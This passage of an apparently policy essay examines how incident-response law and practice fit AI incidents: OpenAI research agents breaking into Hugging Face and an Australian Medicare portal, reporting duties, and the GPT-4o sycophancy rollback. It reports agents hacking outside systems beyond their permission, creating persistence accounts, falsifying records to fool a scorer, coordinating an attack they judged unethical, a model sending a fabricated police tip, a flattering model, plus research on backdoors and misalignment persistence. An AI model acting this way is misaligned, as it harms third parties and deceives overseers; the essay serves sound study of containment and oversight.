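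Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks that only the first company to suffer such an incident can plead ignorance, and that after several of them a repeat is at least "knowing". This argument has force for later cases, since Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed similar hacks by their own models. It also has some force for the July intrusion, because OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet in May and seize control of an internal server in early July. But knowing that one's agents sometimes break out is different from knowing that they are in a particular third party's computers. It sounds more like recklessness, and prosecutors would still have to find someone who meant to gain the access.

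Schneier asked why nobody had charged OpenAI, and how the case differed from the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread across the early internet in 1988 and that he also called an experiment that escaped the lab. One difference is that the worm's author deliberately released it into other people's machines, whatever he expected to happen after that, while OpenAI intended its agents to stay in the sandbox. OpenAI's case differs in the same way from a civil case that Wu (2026) discusses, in which the AI company Perplexity wanted its browser agent on Amazon's site to help customers shop, and a federal court barred it from doing so in March 2026.

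British law has a similar gap. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, raises the question of whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real cyber harm should be an offence. A US Senate bill would address part of the problem by extending the 1986 statute to "AI agent operators", according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026), a short piece on a small news site. The bill's sponsors are Josh Hawley, a Republican who has opened an investigation of the incidents, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat. Bailey doubts that an amendment would help much, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology.

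Regulators and states do not have to prove that anyone meant to hack. Some of CyberScoop's interviewees suggested that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, could treat hacks by agents as an unfair or deceptive business practice. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on its most advanced models without outside oversight. Bonta's civil suit goes furthest. In the passages quoted in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), his office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models that it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape. It dismisses talk of "rogue" systems as science fiction. If that argument succeeds, the companies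 will have a reason to guard against harm that nobody intended.

### Asset response

The repairs were much like those after other hacks. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the machines the agents had taken over, replaced credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that served as message boards. They also reported the new flaws to the maker of the server software and contacted the owners of the outside accounts. OpenAI's account of the response lists CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood, Hugging Face and the software maker among its partners, but lists no federal agency.

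Responders did not need to know why the agents had attacked. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and published its first account before it knew whose agents they were. This is good evidence that asset response is already hazard-centric in practice.

Hugging Face did run into one new difficulty when it tried to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The commercial models it tried first refused to process real attack commands, because their safety filters could not distinguish a responder from a hacker. Its staff switched to an open-weight model on their own machines, and they estimate that the work took hours instead of the usual days. They advised other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

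### What degrading the adversary could mean

Intelligence support is also meant to weaken the adversary. Against a foreign hacking group, this might mean disabling its servers. In the Hugging Face case, the capability was in the model weights on OpenAI's computers, and only OpenAI could act against it. By 23 July it had shut down the workloads that used the family of research models and locked away their weights. It found one more version still running and shut that down on 29 July. As an operation to degrade an adversary, this was unusually complete, and OpenAI did it voluntarily.

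The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released to the public and did not withdraw. OpenAI defends this decision by saying that customers use the model with safeguards that were missing from the test. In an evaluation OpenAI ran afterwards, adding the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT reduced a model's tendency to attack its own test infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI made this measurement itself, on ExploitGym, so it is only partial reassurance about other uses.

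American intelligence agencies would have had a larger role if the intrusion had been traced abroad. Schneier thought it would have caused an international crisis if the model had belonged to a Chinese company. Even if the technical facts had been identical, American officials would have had to judge whether the intrusion was an accident without the transcripts that settled the question in this case, and they would have given the company's denial little credence. For four days in July, before OpenAI made the connection, nobody could have ruled out a foreign source.

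### Whether a misbehaving agent is an adversary

The existing doctrine arguably fits this incident, because responders can treat an agent that behaves like an adversary as one. These agents hid what they were doing, created accounts so that they could return, shared stolen credentials and divided up the work, with one agent handing out hundreds of assignments. OpenAI compared their behaviour to coordinated attacks by "traditional threat actors". On this view, a defender who sees all this on the network should not have to settle philosophical questions about intent before cutting off the agents' access.

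Standard incident response largely works for defenders in a case like this, and the strongest evidence is OpenAI's incomplete clean-up. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found key material and code that the earlier agents had left on OpenAI's server, and used them to regain administrator control, as a returning human intruder would have done. OpenAI needed to hunt for leftovers, revoke every credential and rebuild from scratch, as incident responders always do. Logs also need protection from the agents, which researched ways to falsify their own records. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts they assessed. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to trick the automatic scorer, not human investigators, but a false record misleads an investigator too.

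Much of threat response also relies on adversaries changing their behaviour when they expect punishment. Governments indict hackers and sanction the states and companies behind them to deter others. An agent has no money or freedom to lose. Most of the agents in the attack, including its main coordinators, had stopped running by the morning of 12 July because their test runs had ended, which is partly why the attack subsided. The agents even persuaded one another to sacrifice their own runs. An agent with little of its allotted budget left might agree to an experiment that would make it fail its task, so that the others could learn from it.

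The agents did try to avoid one penalty, a failing score, and according to their records they went to great lengths to escape disqualification. They also wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but most joined anyway because it would help the group. At least one refused because it considered the activity malicious. Behavior like this comes from training and the design of the test, which the developer, unlike a prosecutor, can change.

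Calling the agent an adversary may also draw attention away from the people involved. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, argued in KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* that "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards", and that talk of an AI acting on its own relieves some of the pressure on the company. He went too far when he said that the model had followed its instructions, because nobody had told it to attack Hugging Face. But OpenAI did switch off the filters, restart the tests on 7 July and, by accident, set tasks that had no solution. An investigator looking for an enemy could easily overlook these actions.

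According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious as it mapped out what it could do. This matters to recovery, though it is no defence. A hostile group would probably have kept looking for another way in, or kept the stolen code to sell or use. This attack was unlikely to continue once OpenAI had stopped the test, unless OpenAI started something similar.

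### Correction at the source

OpenAI's remedy moved closer to the cause in stages. It first stopped the ExploitGym runs and, on 20 July, blocked the test from running at all. It then cut off most of the research environment's access to the internet. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven most of the attack, along with training and use of the models derived from it. PPD-41 has no step for stopping a model's training and use. The nearest is eradication, which removes what an intruder has left in a system, but in this case OpenAI's own system was producing the intruder.

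OpenAI's longer-term plan also concentrates on training. It is adding training examples about unauthorised access and harm to third parties, and rewarding models less for exploiting weaknesses in their tests. It will set thresholds for misbehaviour during training to decide whether staff contain a model at once, correct it while training continues, or wait until the next run. A monitor now reads agents' reasoning and actions and alerts staff to suspicious behaviour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. The company says this monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

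The company also rewrote its incident procedures, saying that what agents do may "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". The new protocol involves the researchers who train models as well as the security team, and it specifies who may pause an activity and who may approve restarting it. These are sensible changes after June, when the on-call staff let the test continue. But the decisions remain inside the company, where an internal advisory group and a board committee reviewed the plan.

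After the incident, METR urged AI companies to log such episodes systematically and to have the worst ones investigated, preferably by independent researchers, for the "motives" behind them and the training conditions that produced those motives, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such an investigation would be threat response directed at a training process. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that, according to researchers, better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable. In September, OpenAI had to pause training again after an agent got past several safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

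## The Medicare portal breach of June 2026 and the duty to report

Hugging Face noticed the intruders on its own systems within days, but Services Australia, which runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, did not notice that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its websites. It learned of the breach from an email that OpenAI sent 84 days later.

Laws on reporting cyber incidents are mostly written for cases where the victim finds out first and must then tell the government. Here the company that caused the incident found out first and held nearly all the evidence.

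### A question about medicine spending

The agent had to research public spending on medicines for an internal OpenAI test. The best account of what followed is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Sometime between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Australia (still 18 June in the United States), it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by Services Australia.

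There it found that it could send the server instructions through the public page, without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. It also copied some unpublished aggregate statistics. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

Medicare was one of at least four Australian government sites that OpenAI's agents entered, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). The premier of New South Wales said another was a research database at his state's crime statistics office.

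### Where the three months went

Apparently nobody knew about the breach for the first 54 days. OpenAI found it on 11 August while searching the records of billions of test and training runs for unintended behaviour. Its security team had written up the incident by the next day.

OpenAI then took another 30 days to tell anyone in Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government formally heard of the breach, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It isn't clear whether Altman knew about the breach by then.

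On 10 September, at 2:42 a.m. Australian time, OpenAI emailed a mailbox that Services Australia keeps for public reports of security flaws. Staff checked the mailbox once a day, found the message almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon, and began validating it on Monday. On Tuesday 15 September they confirmed the flaw and, as TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports, notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security and electronic intelligence agency. The prime minister's office, the Australian AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who coordinates the federal response to serious incidents, heard nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 23 September.

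OpenAI's choice of mailbox probably accounts for some of those nine days. OpenAI wrote that a model had entered the server, but it described a "security vulnerability" and sent the email to an address where researchers report flaws that nobody has exploited. Services Australia's team therefore checked whether the flaw was real. OpenAI would presumably have received a faster response by reporting an intrusion to the Coordinator.

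Once the agency knew about the breach, it carried out ordinary asset response. Its technicians confirmed the weakness and repaired and strengthened the system, and analysts worked on it overnight. Albanese said the evidence showed no wider compromise of the network, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), and he wanted investigators to find out why government systems had missed the breach. Threat response hardly started. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

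### When the source of the harm holds the evidence

After an ordinary hack, the victim has the damaged machines and their logs, and the hacker is a stranger who will not cooperate. Reporting laws therefore press the victim to disclose the hack, since it may want to keep quiet to protect its reputation. In the Medicare portal breach, Services Australia could not have reported the breach because it had not seen it. OpenAI knew which model had acted, what task it was doing and what it had done at each step, and OpenAI was also the party that might want to keep quiet to protect its reputation.

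OpenAI was also the only organisation that could search its records for further victims, which is normally a threat response task. Other developers are in the same position. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face intrusion and found no similar cases on Australian sites. Outsiders can do little to check such a statement.

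Victims have one independent source, their own logs, if they have kept them. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga advises organisations to keep audit logs for longer, because notice may come months late, and to treat an agent's record of its own actions as a claim, not as evidence. Mitiga sells security services, but the advice on retention fits the timing of this case, because an agency that deleted its logs after 60 days would have had nothing from June to compare with OpenAI's account.

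He also compares the Medicare delay with two others. On 18 July an Anthropic model sent the police in Philadelphia a fabricated tip, which went undetected for 72 days. Sending a false tip does not require breaking into anything, so the police had no intrusion to find. In the other case, Google's Gemini model hacked three companies in May during a test conducted by an outside laboratory, and Google took roughly four months to confirm the breach. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, put the delay in telling the public at nearly two months, presumably counting from when Google learned of the breach, and add that the company disclosed it only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

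These delays have different causes, and a legal deadline would shorten only some of them. If a 72-hour rule had applied to OpenAI from the day of discovery, Services Australia would have heard by 14 August, 27 days earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before that, or the 72 days in Philadelphia. Because a deadline runs only once somebody notices an incident, developers would also need a duty to look for incidents.

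### Four reporting laws and an incident without an attacker

Two of the laws below come from American states, one from Congress and one from the European Union. None of them clearly applied to an Australian government website, but their definitions show whether a similar breach in the United States or the European Union would have to be disclosed.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who must report |
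|---|---|---|---|
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), 2022 | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours after the organisation reasonably believes it happened; 24 hours after paying a ransom | The critical infrastructure organisation that suffered it |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident: mainly death, injury or catastrophe | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The developer of the AI model |
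| New York's RAISE Act, from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | The developer of the AI model |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident, such as a death or serious damage to property | Without undue delay | The developer of one of the most powerful general-purpose models |

CIRCIA does not require an attacker. It shares NIST's test of harm done "without lawful authority", and an agent that enters a server uninvited has no such authority. The victim must identify whoever it believes is responsible, but only where applicable. The difficulty is who has to report. If the agent had entered an American hospital's statistics page, the hospital would have had no duty to report for the 84 days in which it suspected nothing. OpenAI would have had no duty to report, because its own systems were not harmed. Once OpenAI told the hospital, the hospital's lawyers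 would still have had to decide whether a few internal files and a test file amounted to a "substantial" loss of confidentiality.

Organisations have no duty to report under CIRCIA until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, missed Congress's October 2025 deadline, and moved its target to May 2026. CISA may have published the rule or delayed it again since then, but Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November 2026 that no federal law clearly required companies to report breakouts by their AI agents.

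SB 53 puts the duty to report on the developer, who is the right party in a case like this. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident. One is loss of control of a model, which does not mention an attacker but counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The third is theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Medicare agent hurt nobody, and the controls it got past belonged to Services Australia, not OpenAI.

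The Medicare breach was much smaller than the Hugging Face intrusion. California officials said even that intrusion fell below the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI policy research institute GovAI.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, came close to covering the breach. It would have required a report when a model acted autonomously, other than at a user's request, and the episode gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. An agent that responds to a refusal by hacking a government server arguably gives such evidence. The amended law instead uses essentially California's definition, as does Illinois' SB 315, and both take effect at the beginning of 2027. Both states shortened the reporting deadline, but developers will rarely have to report under this definition. According to Fischer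 and Presta, no breakout so far has clearly met it.

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition also doesn't require an attacker. The European Commission has said in non-binding guidance that cybersecurity breaches count. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models.

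The European duty has had more effect than its wording suggests. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the EU's AI Office, though Fischer and Presta doubt that the law required it to. The AI Office judged the report inadequate and opened an investigation. A vague duty to report to a regulator who can ask further questions may therefore produce more information than a precise duty that no incident triggers. But this is only one case, and the investigation has not yet tested the definition. The Medicare breach would be harder to fit under the duty because it did little damage, happened outside the EU and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

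The three AI laws apply even when there is no attacker, but mostly only after a disaster. CIRCIA covers lesser harm but relies on the victim knowing about it. Neither the AI laws nor CIRCIA covers a small, unnoticed intrusion by a developer's own agent, though such incidents could give warning of a larger one.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force set up in October 2026, has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The task force put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the disclosure process. No statute backs this instruction, and the practices federal agencies published the same month are voluntary. Companies sometimes report without being required to. Anthropic, for example, told the government that a model under test had submitted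 20 incomplete visa applications through a real State Department website in May and August, after a practice version of the form failed to load.

### What Australia decided to change

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave evidence to the parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He apologised, said the company's response had not been good enough, and supported a mandatory reporting law. He said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm that sounds if a model uses the internet in an unexpected way. He said this had let OpenAI tell New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. If that is right, the improvement came mostly from earlier detection, which a reporting deadline would not have provided. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI has also conceded it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of finishing its investigation first.

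Six days later the committee wrote to Albanese with early advice. It wanted independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). This would directly address the problem that only the company can see its records.

Albanese had also ordered a rapid review, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) with the cyber agencies and Services Australia. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* asked reviewers to examine reporting thresholds and pathways, how officials escalate an incident, and whether existing offences and penalties were adequate. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations. Albanese said they included mandatory reporting, but the third recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting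 and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Ministers have announced a new AI safety regulator to enforce the standards and are weighing a criminal offence of failing to prevent such conduct, but they have not said how soon companies will have to report.

The government did not publish the review's findings, so the tabled emails remain the main evidence on how its agencies handled the warning. Albanese said the new standards would set out a proper way to notify the government. That matters about as much as the deadline, because OpenAI's email went unread for a day and a half.

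The parliamentary committee's final report, released in November, addresses the concern that companies will hesitate to give regulators evidence against themselves. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that regulators could not penalise companies using information they must disclose to certain authorities, but could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they found. GovAI likewise suggests piloting legal protection for early and candid reports. Such protection is reasonable where the company holds the only record, although it reduces deterrence somewhat and a company could disclose early mainly to gain the protection.

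GovAI's other proposals would close more of the gap in the American and European laws. They would require developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use, which is where the Medicare breach began. Developers would also have to preserve specified data and make it easier to trace an agent to its developer, so that a victim who does notice something can find out whom to ask.

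Lower thresholds would bring in many trivial or mistaken reports, and OpenAI's wish to check its facts before alarming a foreign government was not absurd. But CIRCIA already addresses this by requiring a first report within 72 hours and updates as the victim learns more, so victims don't have to finish investigating before they report. Lawmakers could require the same of developers.

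## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the withdrawal of a misbehaving model

The agent in the Medicare breach gained unauthorized access to a server, so technicians had a weakness to close. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, damaged no computers, but it made the model flatter users. Users reported that it praised them even when they said they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also describes the updated model as endorsing harmful ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

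The episode involved no intrusion or attacker, and the model was doing what its training had rewarded. As a case of harmful advice, it probably fell outside PPD-41's definition of a cyber incident. Only the doctrine's third assumption, that there is an earlier state to restore, was useful.

### How the update passed OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short and attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. Sycophancy here means pleasing the user at the expense of honesty. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), came out on 2 May and is much more detailed. Willison (2025), a software developer who follows AI closely, had found the first explanation thin but compared the second to "a good outage postmortem".

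OpenAI refines its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For the April update, OpenAI combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that users' ratings sometimes favoured agreeable answers. The company published no experiment that isolated the effect of each change, so this diagnosis is plausible but unconfirmed.

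Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This user trial was very unlikely to catch the model's flattery, because it measured approval, which flattery tends to win.

The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers on subjects like suicide and health. The testing therefore shared some of the cyber doctrine's bias toward looking for people with bad intentions. OpenAI did not measure sycophancy as part of its release process, even though its researchers were already studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model.

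Some staff who tried the model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, which was the closest OpenAI came to catching the problem before release. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against good test scores and positive feedback from users. It released the update, and later called that the wrong decision.

### The rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. It monitored early use over the weekend, while examples of the model's flattery spread on social media, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong.

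Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the wording. The old prompt reportedly told the model to match the user's "vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking", and the revised one told it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version before paying subscribers, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025).

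Under NIST's guide, the new prompt was containment and the rollback was recovery. There was no separate eradication step because the fault was spread through the model's weights and OpenAI could only replace the whole model. For the post-incident phase, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release even when it is hard to measure, and announce small updates as well as large ones.

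OpenAI could restore the previous version because it had kept a copy and ran the model on its own servers. None of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had to do anything. After the CrowdStrike outage, by contrast, technicians had to visit many of the crashed computers one by one.

The rollback only changed what the model wrote from then on, so it did not help anyone who had already stopped taking medication with ChatGPT's encouragement. Under PPD-41, asset responders look for others at risk, and the equivalent here would have been to search conversations for people who had received dangerous advice and contact them. OpenAI did not mention doing this in either account. It would have raised awkward privacy questions, but so does much ordinary victim notification.

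### What "known-good" can mean for a model

A responder who doubts a file can compare it with a trusted copy. If the two match exactly, nobody has altered the file. The same check would reveal tampering with model weights, but it can't show whether the model behaved well, and no trusted reference for good behaviour exists to compare it with.

The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored may have been sycophantic too. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". If the main reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check, the model already had some tendency to flatter before the update. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it may not have known reliably how sycophantic the earlier version was. It described that version's responses as "more balanced", which only compares them with the update's.

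Outside experts had similar doubts. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a Stanford group on trustworthy AI, told Goldman that fully fixing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, warned that training a model not to flatter people may only teach it to avoid obvious flattery. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Adler also asked what tests for sycophancy would have shown if OpenAI had run them.

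Very large numbers of people had used the earlier version without an outcry on this scale. That counts in its favour, but it is mostly evidence about faults that users notice and dislike, and many users enjoy flattery.

Experiments on deliberately damaged models support both the hope that an earlier version will be sound and the worry that it won't. They study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) supports the hope. It evaluated more than a million responses from GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models, and found that only two of the 12 became misaligned consistently. The models learned the coding task before they began to misbehave, so a developer who had saved copies at intervals during training could go back to one that had the new skill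 without the bad behaviour.

A model may pass tests and still be faulty. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 percent were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions. It also behaved normally when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. If a company had stored such a model as its previous version, it would pass the usual tests, and responders would restore it without knowing it was faulty.

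For a model, then, "known-good" means only that nobody found a fault using particular tests under particular conditions. Even that is less certain when models recognise a test and behave differently during it. In October 2026, federal agencies advised responders to rebuild from a verified baseline. Responders who do so would want to know which tests that version passed and what data it was trained on. Anyone who knew about the recipes could easily have found the fishing-trip answers.

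### Whether retraining repairs a model

If no earlier version is sound, the developer has to retrain the model or give it up. Retraining may not remove the fault. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared, and found that standard safety training could leave the behaviour in place. In some cases, training against the behaviour taught the models to recognise the trigger better and so hide the behaviour, according to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey. The researchers planted the behaviour on purpose, so the result shows that safety training can fail, but not how often it fails on faults that arise by accident.

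Later work has found much the same pattern in an easier case. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it misaligned, and then tried to repair it with up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The repaired model was almost never misaligned on standard questions. But when they told it to write its answer inside Python code, which resembled the bad training data, it gave misaligned answers 0.41 percent of the time, compared with zero for a GPT-4o without the bad training. The retraining clearly helped a lot, but at ChatGPT's scale, misaligned answers at even that rate could reach many people.

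A repair also has to survive later training, because developers keep updating their models. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They trained the model on insecure code until 29.5 percent of its answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, repaired it in several ways, and then trained it on insecure code again.

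| Method of repair | Misaligned answers after the repair | After 18,000 more insecure-code examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of good answers | 3.83% | 14.82% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.15% | 6.28% |
| Reinforcement learning that starts partway through bad answers | 1.02% | Under 2% |

The researchers devised the last method themselves. Earlier research had found that safety training mostly changes the first few words of a response, so a model that starts a bad answer tends to continue it. They therefore saved bad answers from the damaged model, cut them off at random points, had the model continue from there, and rewarded it for recovering.

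Their second experiment was less encouraging. They trained the same model to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint, and it did so on 70.3 percent of the questions it could otherwise answer correctly. Their method cut this rate to 2 percent, but training on 2,000 more examples of cheating raised it to 21.8 percent. Training instead on 6,000 examples of ordinary reasoning without cheating raised it only to 4.1 percent, compared with 11.1 percent for a model repaired with good examples alone. On a smaller model, training on good examples held up better than their method against a large amount of cheating data.

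It is hard to tell which of these conditions is closer to real life. A company that has found the cause of a fault would presumably stop using the bad data, so the milder figures would apply. But OpenAI considered users' ratings a useful signal, and if it kept using them in later updates, the model would have remained under some of the same training pressure that caused the fault.

An Anthropic study from August 2026 offers the most encouraging evidence and suggests how quickly a model could be repaired. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave the retraining to AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents worked for up to 48 hours on each of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including sycophancy, deception and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Each agent read the research literature,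 proposed a method, trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes and received a score, and the five shared their results.

The score measured what share of the gap between the model's original performance and perfect performance the method closed across three to five public tests. Agents never saw the test questions and could not copy answers from a stronger model. A method failed if it clearly reduced the model's general ability.

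The agents reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour. In the best runs they closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. The improvement also appeared on a test the agents had not known about, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents did better than 28 experienced researchers who each had up to eight hours to devise a method, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmissions of an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

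Another experiment looks more like an emergency repair. Chen and colleagues had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, work on an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its safety training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours, and the best set, with around 2,400 examples, closed 65 percent of the gap. The released Opus 4.8 reached 72 percent after Anthropic's full training. If a company could do this with a model already in use, it could have a partial repair ready within three days.

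There are two reasons not to count on these agents. First, Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training, which is where He and colleagues saw many repairs weaken. Second, the agents need a test to work towards. The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but its later title covers only "well-characterized" failures. In April 2025 OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so agents like these would have needed somebody to write one first. Even with tests, sycophancy was among the harder problems. In separate runs on a small model, the complete system closed only 23 to 29 percent of the gap. An earlier agent built for the same purpose, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), also reduced sycophancy.

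*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) raises the broader objection that, where humans find it hard to judge the work, automated safety research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving a developer confident in a model that was still unsafe. This applies less to faults with good tests. But an emergency is quite likely to involve a new fault that nobody has learned to measure, and a company under pressure to restore its service will want to believe that the repair worked.

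On present evidence, retraining usually suppresses unwanted behaviour, often very well, but it isn't eradication, because nobody can confirm that the behaviour has gone. It makes sense to revert to the earlier version first, as OpenAI did, even if that version is imperfect, so that nobody has to rush the retraining. The repaired model then needs monitoring after release, especially in situations that resemble the data that caused the fault.

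### What withdrawal costs

Rolling back GPT-4o caused little disruption. Users lost any improvements from the update, such as fresher data, but kept a chatbot that worked much as it had the week before. Withdrawing a model with no adequate predecessor would be far more disruptive.

A sudden withdrawal would also hurt people who rely on the model personally. OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. This use made the flattery dangerous, and the people a flattering model has harmed most may also be the most attached to it, and so the most hurt by losing it.

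If a developer shut down a model without warning, the businesses and public services that build it into their software would all lose it at once. If hospital systems stopped working as a result, the shutdown might well count as a cyber incident under PPD-41, even though the misbehaviour that prompted it did not. CISA and the White House would then have to find out which services had failed, sector by sector, as they did in July 2024. It would be better to ask the developer which services use the model before the shutdown, but PPD-41 gives nobody that task, and OpenAI made its decisions alone over a weekend.

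## GPT-6 Astra's cyber rating of September 2026, a test result as the emergency

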